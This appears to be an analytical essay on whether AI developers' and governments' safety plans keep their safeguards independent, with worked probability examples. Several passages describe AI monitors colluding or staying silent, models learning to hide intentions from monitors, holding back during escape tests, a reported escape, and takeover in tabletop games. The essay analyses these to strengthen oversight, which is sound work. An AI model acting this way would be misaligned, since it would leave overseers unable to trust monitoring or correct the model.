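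These figures measure how long it takes to write rules, not how quickly an existing authority can respond to an emergency. The speed of a response depends more on the voting rule than on the number of bodies, because separation slows a halt only when the authorities need each other's consent. Suppose an authority takes ten days on average to recognize a danger, with the same chance of doing so each day until it does. If any one of three such authorities can order a halt, the first acts after 3.3 days on average. If two must agree, the average is 8.3 days, and if all three must agree, it is 18.3.

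A single authority has a clearer advantage after the halt. Stopping a model is one simple act, but tracing stolen copies, warning victims and repairing computers require many people to work together. Three agencies giving different orders could waste the time gained by the quick halt.

However, Cihon and colleagues warn that a central body can be brittle. Lobbyists need to win over only one institution, and an ineffective institution that survives may block a better replacement. A fragmented system would fail as badly only if all its parts failed at once. But a powerful company can afford to lobby all the bodies in a fragmented system, while its critics may struggle to follow even two. Cihon and colleagues suggest measures such as expiry dates to keep a central body from becoming rigid.

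Whether to have one authority or several should depend partly on which failure a planner fears most. If the main danger is that officials lack skill, one well-funded authority may do better than several competing for the same few experts. A second authority can help when capture is the main danger, even if it is less competent, as long as the same people can't easily capture it too.

### Sharing information but not control

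Aviation has shared safety information and separate authorities that can each ground planes. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near accidents from pilots and others, removed the names, and published many of the reports in a database. NASA can't punish an airline or ground a plane, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its foreign counterparts can.

Regulators' separate powers to ground aircraft mattered in March 2019, when a Boeing 737 MAX crashed for the second time in five months. Many countries had relied on the FAA's original approval of the aircraft. China's regulator grounded it the next day and the EU's a day later, while the FAA was still saying it had no basis to. The FAA followed on 13 March. Separate approvals also slowed the aircraft's return to service. The FAA cleared it in November 2020 and the EU in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not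 resume passenger flights until January 2023. Some of that extra delay may have been due more to trade disputes than to safety.

AI regulators could read the same reports of break-ins and near misses but decide separately whether to stop a model. Each would still need some evidence of its own, in case a company left an incident out.

Splitting a halt into two stages would make false alarms less disruptive. Any one of the three monitors could order a three-day hold, during which the other two would look again. A longer halt would need a second monitor to agree. If, on the second look, a monitor finds half the dangers it had missed and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms, this design would miss about 0.8% of dangers and impose a long halt in about 2% of safe cases. Letting any one monitor order a long halt would cause seven times as many long false halts, while requiring two of the three to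 agree before any halt would miss more than three times as many dangers.

This works only if the second review produces new evidence. If the other two monitors only reread the first one's report, they might repeat its mistake or approve the run to avoid an argument. They would do better to run their own tests during the hold, with one person responsible for confirming that each monitor has finished before anyone restarts the run.

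## Do AI developers' plans seek independent safeguards?

A second monitor can run its own tests during a hold only if someone has already hired it, trained it and given it access. The developer makes these arrangements for most AI safeguards now in use, so its published plan is the natural place to look for them.

Google DeepMind set out its plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Anthropic relies on its Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, July 2026), a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports. OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September 2026 and a broader account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, in November.

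The table applies eight tests to these plans.

| Does the plan... | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| name shared failure as a problem? | Yes, for testers and AI monitors | Assumes later layers catch what earlier ones miss | Partly; warns against relying on one safeguard |
| spread safeguards across jurisdictions? | Leaves governance outside its scope | Makes recommendations for the whole industry | Answers Californian and EU law with one framework |
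| spread them across kinds of institution? | Suggests outside partners for some tests | Lets a trust approve outside reviewers | Relies mainly on internal review and a board committee |
| spread them across funders? | Google pays for its own layers | Anthropic pays for its own layers | OpenAI pays for its own layers |
| spread them across technical methods? | Yes | Partly; its misuse layers depend heavily on classifiers | Yes |
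| set triggers that need no fresh decision? | Partly; dangerous test results call for protections | Mostly deadlines for reports | Yes, for serious alerts that staff can't explain |
| keep people and infrastructure apart? | Recommends a separate team of testers | Restricts staff access to sensitive systems | Cuts training off from the internet, but shares one stop control |
| estimate the cost? | Calls for research on trade-offs | Tries to limit delays for users | Puts monitoring at about 20% extra computing |

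### Google DeepMind's two lines of defense

Shah and colleagues concentrate on the danger that a person could misuse an AI system and the danger that the system could knowingly act against its developer's wishes, which they call misalignment. They propose two lines of defense against misalignment. Training should give the model the intended goals. If it doesn't, monitoring and computer security should limit the damage, much as a company protects itself against a disloyal employee.

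They discuss shared failure directly in two places. They want the red team, which attacks safeguards to test them, to be separate from the people who build those safeguards, "to reduce the risk of shared blind spots". They also want any argument that relies on AI monitors to account for possible collusion, because a monitor could be misaligned and choose not to report what it sees.

However, both lines of defense would use *amplified oversight*, in which AI systems help people judge work they couldn't judge alone, for example through debate between two copies of a model. Shah and colleagues would use it to guide training and in the stronger monitors that review suspicious actions. If the AI helpers overlook a certain kind of flaw, training could reward it and the monitors could miss it.

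Suppose each line fails 10% of the time, and half of those failures come from faulty oversight that disables both. The beta-factor formula then gives a 5.25% chance that both lines fail, compared with 1% if they were independent. Limits on what the model can access are probably the most independent part of the second line, because they do not depend on anyone judging the model's work.

Shah and colleagues also suggest not training the model on the monitor's verdicts, since the model might learn to hide bad behavior instead of giving it up. This is an easy way to stop one safeguard from weakening another.

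Google's plan to prevent misuse includes refusal training, monitoring, restricted access and protection against theft. Google adds these protections only if tests find a dangerous capability. If one test misses the capability, Google could therefore omit several protections at once, however different they are.

### Chains of conditions and alternative routes

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* (Michael Dickens, 2026) criticizes plans like Google's for depending on too many assumptions. A *depth-first* plan is a chain of steps that each depend on some condition, so the plan fails if any one condition is false. A *breadth-first* plan contains alternative routes that depend on different conditions. For example, if action X needs only condition A, action Y needs only B, and action Z needs only C, the plan works even if two of the three conditions are false.

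If a chain has eight independent conditions, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all eight are true is 43% (0.9⁸). If there are instead three independent alternative routes, each with a 70% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 97% (1 − 0.3³).

Correlation from shared causes raises the chance that the chain works and lowers the chance that at least one of the alternative routes does. If the eight conditions always held or failed together, the chain would work 90% of the time. If the three routes always succeeded or failed together, they would work only 70% of the time. Dickens accepts in a footnote that the joint probability of the conditions matters more than their number. A plan with several routes still needs an argument that the routes fail separately.

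He reads Google's plan as resting on at least eight conditions. The table compares each with what Shah and colleagues wrote.

| Dickens's condition | Google's text |
|---|---|
| AI improves without unexpectedly large jumps | Relies on this openly, but allows for very fast progress |
| There is enough time to work out protections | Expects little time if AI speeds up research, and favors protections that are quick to add |
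| Somebody can tell which level of capability is dangerous | Bases protections against misuse on such levels |
| Tests can bring out dangerous capabilities | Depends on this for the same reason |
| The AI that helps with alignment is aligned, easy to catch, or safe to use anyway | Uses AI for oversight, but plans for misaligned monitors |
| Google will spend enough computing power on alignment research | Treats automated research as a way to speed up the work, not as the main aim |
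| An AI able to solve alignment is not itself an existential threat | Does not make such an AI its main target |
| An AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment | Leaves the new risks of superintelligence to future work |

The text supports the first four conditions well. The last three fit it less well because Dickens assumes that the plan requires AI to solve alignment. Shah and colleagues say their approach could serve this purpose, but that this is not its main goal. They call the paper a roadmap rather than a solution. The last three conditions would matter if Google later relied on AI researchers to deal with superintelligence.

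Dickens also goes too far in claiming that the whole plan fails if any condition is false. Google could misjudge which capabilities are dangerous and still catch a misaligned model through its second line of defense. He does acknowledge that the two lines provide "a little bit of breadth", but wants more at every level of the plan.

The dispute over sudden jumps is harder to settle. *On Google's Safety Plan* quotes an exchange in which a critic says smooth progress is too uncertain to base a safety case on. A defender of the plan replies that it can handle jumps larger than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but concedes that the assumption could be wrong. The plan would be stronger if it stated what Google would do in that case. Dickens asks all AI companies for such a fallback, and wants governments to require separate plans for slow and fast progress. He wrote most of his essay in 2025 and says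 he is unsure how much companies' plans have changed since.

### Clymer's three endings

*Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, published by the safety researcher Joshua Clymer in January 2025, is broader. It recommends a plan for a hypothetical developer called Magma, which wants to behave responsibly but has competitors. Magma could finish its task by building AI systems trustworthy enough to replace its human researchers, helping to bring about a long pause among the leading developers, or deliberately letting others overtake it. Until AI greatly speeds up AI research, Magma would expand its models' capabilities aggressively while preparing its security, safety research and warnings to the public.

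A coordinated pause requires agreement from other developers, and perhaps governments, while Magma could give up its lead on its own. The plan therefore does better than a single chain on the test of institution types, at least for the pause.

A single mistake could still rule out all three endings. If Magma's leaders wrongly decided that their AI researchers were trustworthy, they would hand over the safety work and see little reason to seek a pause or fall behind. Theft of the model would also undermine all three endings, because the thief could refuse to join a pause and continue the research without Magma's precautions. An outside body with its own evidence about Magma's AI researchers would help guard against misplaced trust in them, but it could do little about a theft after the model was stolen.

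### Anthropic's layers and risk reports

In October 2024, Anthropic gave a non-binding description of its planned layers of protection against misuse: limits on access, classifiers that screen requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring, and a process for finding and fixing weaknesses afterwards. Anthropic designed each layer to catch misuse that got past the earlier ones.

Most of these layers have to recognize dangerous text, so a request that looks like ordinary research could get past several of them. In the company's example of slower monitoring, a small Claude model scanned conversations and passed suspicious ones to a stronger model. Because the stronger model never sees the other conversations, the two together miss at least as many dangers as the small model does alone, though the stronger model reduces false alarms.

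Anthropic also planned to update its classifiers with attacks that the other layers detected. This closes known gaps, but it may also lead every layer to detect the same kinds of attack. Its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses, is more independent because the outsiders choose their own methods.

According to GovAI, the current policy's roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which Anthropic calls "ambitious but achievable" but not "hard commitments". By April 2026 Anthropic had launched the ambitious research projects that the first version listed as a goal, and had replaced that goal with more detailed ones. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi identifies flexibility as the policy's basic design principle. A flexible roadmap can improve as researchers learn, but it gives outsiders little to enforce if the company falls behind.

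A change in April 2026 added some separation. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose some of its directors, gained the power to request outside reviews of risk reports. It can also approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic selects, but it can't choose them itself.

A risk report estimates the danger from all of Anthropic's deployed models, and reviewers, trustees and executives can use it. If the report relied on tests that a model had learned to recognize, it could falsely reassure all three groups. A reviewer who designs new tests would protect against this better than one who only checks the report's reasoning.

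### OpenAI's layers and the models that run them

OpenAI's September guidelines combine alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only the reinforcement learning stage, and that OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Safety cases normally concern whether a system is safe enough to deploy, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Applying them to training makes sense because models did damage before release that summer.

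The November account also covers a model's later use. OpenAI writes that its layers "reduce dependence on any single safeguard" and that if one fails, the others can still prevent or limit harm. This states the layers' purpose but does not show that they fail on different occasions. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it can't yet trust the model's alignment. As a model gains wider access, alignment and controls on the surrounding system matter more. A plan with four layers may therefore have only two strong ones at a given time.

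Some of OpenAI's measures make the layers more independent. OpenAI recommends that the programs that grade a model in training not see its written reasoning, so that the model does not learn to hide its intentions from monitors that read the reasoning later. It also recommends storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, which would make it harder for an agent that escaped its restrictions to erase the evidence.

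The larger problem is that OpenAI uses AI in nearly every layer. Agents help clean the training data, OpenAI's strongest models try to escape from test environments to reveal gaps, and other automated systems investigate alerts. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If a generation of models learned to conceal its aims and protect its own kind, it could leave bad examples in the data, hold back during escape tests and excuse suspicious behavior, weakening all the layers at once. Checkers from another company would reduce the risk somewhat, though their mistakes would still overlap with those of OpenAI's models.

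OpenAI's plan has the clearest trigger for pausing of the three. Help Net Security reports that staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This means they should stop when in doubt, whereas in June staff let an evaluation continue after an alert. But the alert itself may come late, because OpenAI aims to issue it within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble. An agent could therefore keep working for an hour after that sign, which is a long time for a system that works at machine speed.

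IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a central "Control Room" at OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of someone giving the order. OpenAI built this control into the shared computing system that runs its models, so it does not depend on each research team building its own, a task that busy teams might all neglect. However, a fault in the shared system could disable the control for every team. A separate way to cut power or network connections would provide a backup.

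In a rare figure for what a safeguard requires, OpenAI reports that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI also reports significant costs and delays from stronger security, and it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after an escape in September. It moved safety and alignment work to the secured environments first because the new restrictions had delayed that research too. These figures don't show how much more would be needed to make safeguards independent. For example, a second monitoring system from another supplier might add another 20% to computing needs and require staff to run it.

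### One management above every layer

Safeguards within a company share its managers, many of its staff and its deadlines. Making them technically different can't remove this dependence, because the same executives can delay an upgrade to the monitors, shorten the red team's schedule and approve the release.

All three companies have internal bodies to check such decisions. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) reports that Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and the trust. When a Google model reaches an alert threshold, one or more of three internal councils review the company's response. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, which its *Preparedness Framework* defines as a group of the company's own leaders. Senior management can reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the result.

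OpenAI's September guidelines add dissents before a training run and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi welcomes the approvals but would add the board and members of the technical staff as approvers, so that the power to say no is not limited to one level of management.

Suppose a run needs all three signatures. In an ordinary month, each person wrongly approves 30% of unsafe runs, independently of the others, so 2.7% get all three. But in one month out of ten, a deadline makes all of them approve everything. Overall, 12.4% of unsafe runs then go ahead. Requiring a fourth manager's signature would reduce this only to 10.7% if that manager were under the same pressure. Requiring the signature of a board member unaffected by the deadline instead would reduce it to 6.2%, even if the board member wrongly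 approved half of unsafe runs.

Safeguards in different countries can also depend on the same company's management. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses both California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, and uses the term "systemic" risk for the dangers covered by either law. Using one document saves work and helps the company act consistently. But if the company overlooks a danger, California and EU regulators may start from the same incomplete account.

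### What one company cannot supply

No developer can create a foreign regulator, an independent court or a second government, so it would be unfair to fail a company's plan for lacking them. Shah and colleagues' plan covers technical work and leaves out governance, which they consider "equally if not more important." They also want rules that bind everyone, because if only one developer adds protections, a criminal can use a competitor's less secure model.

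Some developers have asked for such institutions. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes for OpenAI that no company, industry or government can meet the challenge alone. He calls for mandatory national safety rules and promises to support state laws until Congress acts. In an essay, OpenAI says that it will unilaterally hold back further scaling when necessary, but that "broader interventions are required".

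OpenAI became more specific on 30 November, when it proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each threshold. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its own September pause as a reason for common standards. This is a fair argument, since a shared rule would reduce the disadvantage any one company faces for being cautious.

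InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI's proposal for limits on superintelligence leaves open who would enforce them and what role governments would have. The proposal would base its thresholds partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. If every developer's trigger relied mainly on perplexity, a model could improve through better reasoning without setting off any of them. OpenAI also proposes other tests, which would help if they could trigger a stop by themselves.

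Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. But because the three companies would write and fund the standards together, any blind spot in the standards would affect all three. A government could reduce this risk by hiring its own experts to test the standards before adopting them.

Developers can also support outside checks without waiting for new institutions. OpenAI could send an evaluator or regulator copies of its unalterable records as it creates them, with confidential details protected. The outside body could then look for incidents the company missed, and managers could not decide afterwards which records to share.

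## Do plans for governments seek independent safeguards?

Governments can set up regulators and courts and sign treaties, which no company can do, and several groups have written plans for governments. The eight tests for developers' plans also apply to these plans, and governments have fewer excuses for failing them.

The most detailed of these plans is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project released in July 2026. One of its six authors is Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who risked his OpenAI shares to keep the right to criticize the company. *AI 2040*, the nonprofit's short announcement, presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarizes the plan's methods as slower research, more openness from AI companies, and power spread across more companies and countries.

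### How Plan A would work

The plan is written as a year-by-year story. In 2029 the United States and China agree to ban *intelligence explosions*, in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. The ban delays superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) from 2030 to 2040.

Both countries declare where their AI chips are and let each other inspect them. Companies publish their training methods and research logs, which lets competitors in other countries catch up, but they don't publish the models or customers' conversations. Each government regulates its own companies, and other countries with large AI programs join later. Development stops for about six months in 2029 while inspectors set up their equipment. It stops again in the 2030s, once AI matches top human experts, until researchers know how to control anything stronger.

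If the deal collapsed, both countries would have far more computing power than when they signed it, and could race faster than before. The plan therefore makes new data centers easy to destroy by placing each country's within the other's reach. The United States would build in Mongolia, and China would build in Canada.

The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening, according to the summary accompanying an interview with Kokotajlo. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt it.

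### What Plan A separates

Kokotajlo worries most that regulators will approve a dangerous system by mistake. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he explains how openness should help. Suppose a Chinese company develops AI that keeps learning on the job, which would weaken safety tests done before release. China's regulator might see no problem, but American regulators, academics and rival companies could read the logs and object. A rival has a commercial reason to point out the danger. He compares this to a court with a lawyer on each side.

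These reviewers are truly separate, because they answer to different governments and want different things. But a foreign regulator can only object to a project, not stop it. Suppose each of two regulators independently misses 30% of dangerous projects. If either could stop a project, 9% of the dangerous ones would go ahead. If the foreign regulator has to persuade the other country and succeeds half the time, 19.5% would go ahead (30% × (1 − 70% × 50%)). Both regulators would also read the same logs, so both could miss a danger that the logs don't record.

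In *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, explains that AIs from other companies and countries would monitor each AI system and report anything suspicious to people. The data centers' outside connections would also be so slow that copying a model over them would take decades. This limit is a good backup for the monitors because it doesn't depend on them noticing anything.

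Plan A's AI monitors would be less independent than their different countries of origin suggest. Models from different companies already share many errors. Open research would give the plan more human reviewers, but it would also let every company copy the best training methods, including any flaw in them, which would probably make the monitors more alike.

The clearest reasoning about separate failures is in the plan for destroying chips. Each new chip would stop working unless the rival country kept sending it a code. Kokotajlo worries that somebody could hack this mechanism or build in a back door, so he also recommends the foreign sites. A flaw in the chips would not make a site in Mongolia easier to defend.

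The table applies the eight tests to Plan A and adds what would happen to each feature if the agreement collapsed.

| Does Plan A... | What it offers | If the deal collapses |
|---|---|---|
| name shared failure as a problem? | Partly; it adds a second way to destroy chips in case the first fails | Both ways still depend on a government's decision |
| spread safeguards across jurisdictions? | Yes; each country regulates its own companies and can examine the others | Regulators lose their view of other countries |
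| spread them across kinds of institution? | Yes; regulators, academics, rivals and the public can all read the logs | Publication probably stops |
| spread them across funders? | Partly; companies in several countries pay for frontier work, but who pays outside reviewers is less clear | Companies still pay, but now to win a race |
| spread them across technical methods? | Yes; AI monitors, human review, research on models' internal workings and restricted connections | Companies may drop methods that slow them down |
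| set triggers that need no fresh decision? | Partly; chips stop when codes stop arriving | Someone still has to decide to stop sending them |
| keep people and infrastructure apart? | Yes; new data centers are abroad, and other companies' AIs do the monitoring | Governments are supposed to destroy the new data centers |
| estimate the cost? | Partly; monitoring hardware adds perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data center | Destruction would cost a large and growing share of both economies |

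### What depends on the deal

Most of the right-hand column describes one common-cause failure, the collapse of the agreement. The agreement makes the logs public, keeps inspectors in the data centers and removes the pressure to race, so its collapse would weaken almost every other safeguard. One author estimates about a 50% chance that such a slowdown breaks down or seriously weakens within ten years. Alexander compares the agreement to arms control treaties. Russia suspended New START, which limited nuclear weapons, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026.

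The AI Futures Project has also played through the plan in about ten tabletop exercises. These went better on average than its other games, which had no such agreement at the start. But Kokotajlo recalls that in roughly two of them, a new administration lifted the limits and a misaligned AI later took over. Players' choices are weak evidence of how likely this is, but they show how one election could remove several safeguards at once.

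Kokotajlo has since changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before asking China to do the same. One rule he suggests would require frontier developers to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and training. He guesses this might slow AI progress by 25% to 50%. Such a law would not need China's consent and could outlast a failed agreement, though a president who left the agreement in order to race would probably want to repeal the law too.

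A scientific discovery could do as much damage as a political collapse. In an AI Futures Project discussion thread, a critic argues that researchers might publish an algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. Tracking chips and inspecting or destroying large data centers would then fail together. The critic proposes restricting what researchers can tell each other. An author replies that this would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but is open to stricter rules if governments want them. The plan tries to slow work on new algorithms and relies mainly on additional chips for progress.

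Kokotajlo also replies in the interview that if a secret project with about 1% of the world's computing power could soon reach superintelligence, today's largest companies could get there much faster. The present race would then be even more dangerous, he argues. That is a good reason to slow down early, but it does not give the plan a safeguard that would still work after the discovery.

### Would anyone destroy the computers?

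Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that the plan could make a breakdown much worse. Under Plan A, computing power would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and by another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. So

speed-up = 5ᵏ, where k is the number of tenfold increases.

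The explosion would be 25 times faster with k = 2 in 2033, and 625 times faster with k = 4 in 2040. Progress that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Companies would also know about algorithms that the agreement had banned as too dangerous, and a cheater could start using them at once.

Everything then depends on destroying the data centers in time. Forethought doubts that governments could detect a violation within days, or destroy the data centers before the cheater had copied its models elsewhere or sent troops to defend the sites. Most of all, it doubts that governments would choose to attack. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would also deter a country from enforcing this agreement, because China would expect to lose its own data centers if it destroyed America's.

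China would also fall further behind the United States. Each country would keep a reserve of chips that the other could not easily destroy, in proportion to what it owned before the deal. By Forethought's figures, China would go from more than half as much computing power as the United States to a tenth as much. The destruction would also have to extend beyond data centers, because factories and robots could soon replace any data centers that were destroyed.

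Kokotajlo replies that the high cost of destroying computers is intentional, because countries should do it only to prevent something worse, not over a tariff. He thinks that even if one country claimed it could build superintelligence safely and the others were not frightened enough to act, the world would be better off than without the deal, because it would have had several more years to study the problem.

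This is a better answer to the charge that the plan is worse than doing nothing than to the doubt about independence. Destroying the computers protects only against a danger that governments recognize. If they wrongly believe a system is safe, regulators approve it and nobody orders the destruction, so one mistake defeats both safeguards. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction automatically when they detect a violation. That would remove the need for a new decision, but a false alarm could then ruin two economies.

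Forethought would rather start by banning new chip factories and data centers and letting algorithms improve slowly. If this went badly, governments could add computing power later, but they would find it very hard to give up data centers they had already built. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative and says he would be happy with it. He still leans the other way, because nobody can uninvent an algorithm and because extra computing power would let companies use safer methods that are, say, ten times less efficient. Forethought is also unsure which is safer overall. Its version is clearly better for independence, because the next safeguard would have less to deal with if the agreement failed.

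### Who settles a disagreement?

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A covers in detail how countries could see and destroy each other's computing power but barely covers how they would settle disputes before resorting to destruction. In the story, when American and Chinese regulators disagree about AI that learns on the job, the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell until Xi Jinping gives in. The critic asks whether the plan is to have regular standoffs like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

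The critic points to the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedures are supposed to produce a different result than a contest of strength would. Without something similar, governments may refuse to sign, because they would be giving a rival the power to cripple their economy. The rival might use that power for reasons unrelated to AI, for instance if its own economy depended less on computing. It would also be unclear when to act. Radar can detect missiles in the air, but the only sign of a dangerous training run might be a disagreement among experts.

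A member of the Plan A team answers that the team debated how much structure to include, and invites critics to propose something better. The team member also argues that openness and the power to destroy chips already improve on the status quo. They may, but they don't make the two regulators a dependable pair of checks, because Plan A reveals the regulators' disagreements but leaves the outcome to whichever government has more bargaining power.

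### Plans to stop development

Other plans start from different ideas about who should be in control. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 paper by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI, compares four scenarios. Governments could regulate private companies lightly, the United States could run a national project, rival countries could restrain each other by threatening sabotage, or the world could build an "off switch" and then halt dangerous development.

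The paper favors the scenario in which countries build an off switch, meaning the laws, institutions and technology needed to stop AI development. The switch's best feature as a safeguard is that countries could build it before they agree to use it, so a halt would not have to wait for years of preparation once a danger became obvious. But the paper treats its scenarios mainly as alternatives, and gives less attention to what should still work if someone captures the switch or refuses to press it.

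MIRI's proposed international agreement would turn the halt into law. *Article IV* of a draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of MIRI's leaders, would require no approval for training runs below 10²² operations, one ten-thousandth of the threshold in California's law. A country that discovered a run above the treaty's limits would have to report and halt it, and the run could resume only with approval from a new international agency.

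The strongest argument for MIRI's approach is that it relies far less on expert judgment than Plan A does. Plan A's regulators must decide whether each new system is safe, while MIRI's inspectors would mostly count chips and operations. Kokotajlo accepts this and says that anyone very afraid of regulators' mistakes should prefer a complete shutdown. MIRI's rule that a run stays halted until someone approves it is also one of the better triggers in these plans.

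However, the draft leaves the remaining judgment to a single agency. The agency would keep information about declared runs to itself unless it found a violation, so other countries might be unable to notice what it had missed. This secrecy is meant to keep dangerous methods from spreading. Exceptions for particular activities would need a two-thirds vote of the agency's council, which protects against one careless member but not against an error in the report they all read. MIRI accepts that its agreement would also mean giving up useful AI, hurting financial markets and creating some opportunities for authoritarian abuse.

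*A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, also begins with a ban. It would prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years and separately prohibit steps toward it, such as building AI systems that improve other AI systems. If inspectors misjudged whether a project was aiming at superintelligence, they might still catch it breaking one of the other rules. For the longer term, the plan proposes an international commission to set rules, a tribunal to hear disputes and a joint laboratory. The tribunal would supply some of what Plan A's critics find missing. But one treaty would create all three bodies, so a country that left the treaty could escape all of them.

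### Plans that don't need a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base their *Superintelligence Strategy* on sabotage instead of agreement. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, any country that makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project. They combine this deterrence with measures to keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and other hostile groups.

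This plan has no treaty that could collapse. Each country watches its rivals with its own spies and acts in its own interest, so capturing one government does not disable another. Of all the plans, this one probably separates jurisdictions the most, but it also has the most obvious risk of starting a war.

Its two halves can work against each other, because a data center that is hard for thieves to break into is also hard for a rival to sabotage. Deterrence also protects only against a project that a rival notices and fears, so two countries that both trusted a flawed alignment method might each build a dangerous system and see no reason to stop the other. Critics of Plan A similarly complain that its signals are unclear, but Plan A at least gives outsiders the research logs.

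Gladstone AI, a consulting firm, wrote *Defense in Depth* for the US State Department in 2024. The plan starts with temporary safeguards and better emergency preparation, and adds money for safety research. Congress would then create a regulator for advanced AI and make developers liable for harm. The United States would also seek international rules and joint control of the chip supply.

The aim stated in the plan's title is the right one, and the design partly achieves it. A court could hold a developer liable even after a regulator had approved its model, and the United States could adopt its measures without waiting for other countries. The weakness is that nearly all the early safeguards come from one federal government. A president who opposed AI regulation could cancel the temporary rules, appoint a friendly regulator and abandon the negotiations, leaving the courts as the only safeguard.

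### One project or a network of laboratories

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers what would happen if the US government took direct control of AGI development, and proposes seven safety features for such a project. Centralization would end the race between American companies, bring scarce safety experts together and leave fewer copies of the most dangerous models to steal. The project could also slow down without asking a competitor to do the same.

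However good the seven features were, the same leaders would control them all, just as a company's executives control its layers of safeguards. If those leaders chose to override all seven to beat China, an eighth feature inside the project would not help. A court or a congressional committee with its own access and staff would help more.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, proposed a network of nonprofit laboratories in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, a 2023 article in the *Journal of Democracy*. Several democratic governments would fund the laboratories, which would study safe AI and develop defenses against AI systems that escape human control. He wants more than one laboratory so that if a government captured one, or its researchers made a serious mistake, the others could notice and respond.

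Whether the network of laboratories is safer depends on the kind of failure, as with the choice between one testing company and several. Adding laboratories makes it less likely that they all fail to build a defense in time, but more likely that at least one loses control of a system nobody can stop. Defensive work should therefore be spread across many laboratories that differ from one another, and the most dangerous experiments should take place in as few places as possible, under several separate authorities.

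### Which plans aim for independence?

Gladstone's plan and Bengio's proposal make independence an aim of their overall design. Plan A does so in places, most clearly in its two ways of destroying chips and its AI monitors from different countries. It also calls for several countries and companies at the frontier, mainly to stop anyone from gaining too much power. A side effect is further separation, because this produces regulators and rivals with reasons to check each other. The rival spies and saboteurs in *Superintelligence Strategy* are a similar by-product of national self-interest.

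All of these plans fail two of the eight tests, at least in part. None appears to require that the bodies checking AI developers have different sources of funding. Bengio's plan comes closest, because several governments would pay for his network. None appears to estimate the cost of independence either. Plan A's figures cover monitoring equipment, but not a second team of inspectors or a second design for the equipment. Missing estimates also affect the test about shared failure, because a planner who identifies the problem but doesn't estimate how often safeguards would fail together can't tell whether the extra separation is worth the cost.

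| Plan | Does it aim for independence? | Tests on which it does best | What could disable several safeguards at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | In places | Jurisdictions, institutions, technical methods | Collapse of the deal, or a shared belief that a dangerous system is safe |
| MIRI's agreement | Mostly aims for a halt | Triggers | A mistake by the central agency, or dangerous AI that needs few chips |
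| Barnett and Scher's off switch | Mostly aims for a halt | Triggers, if countries agree in advance when to use it | Capture of whoever controls the switch |
| *A Narrow Path* | Mostly aims for a ban, with some overlapping rules | Institutions | Major countries leaving the treaty |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | By accident | Jurisdictions | Rivals failing to notice or fear a dangerous project |
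| Gladstone's action plan | Yes | Institutions | A US administration that opposes regulation |
| Centralized US project | Only inside the project | Technical methods, if its safety features really differ | An order from the project's leaders |
| Bengio's network | Yes | Jurisdictions, funders | A flaw in methods that all the laboratories share |
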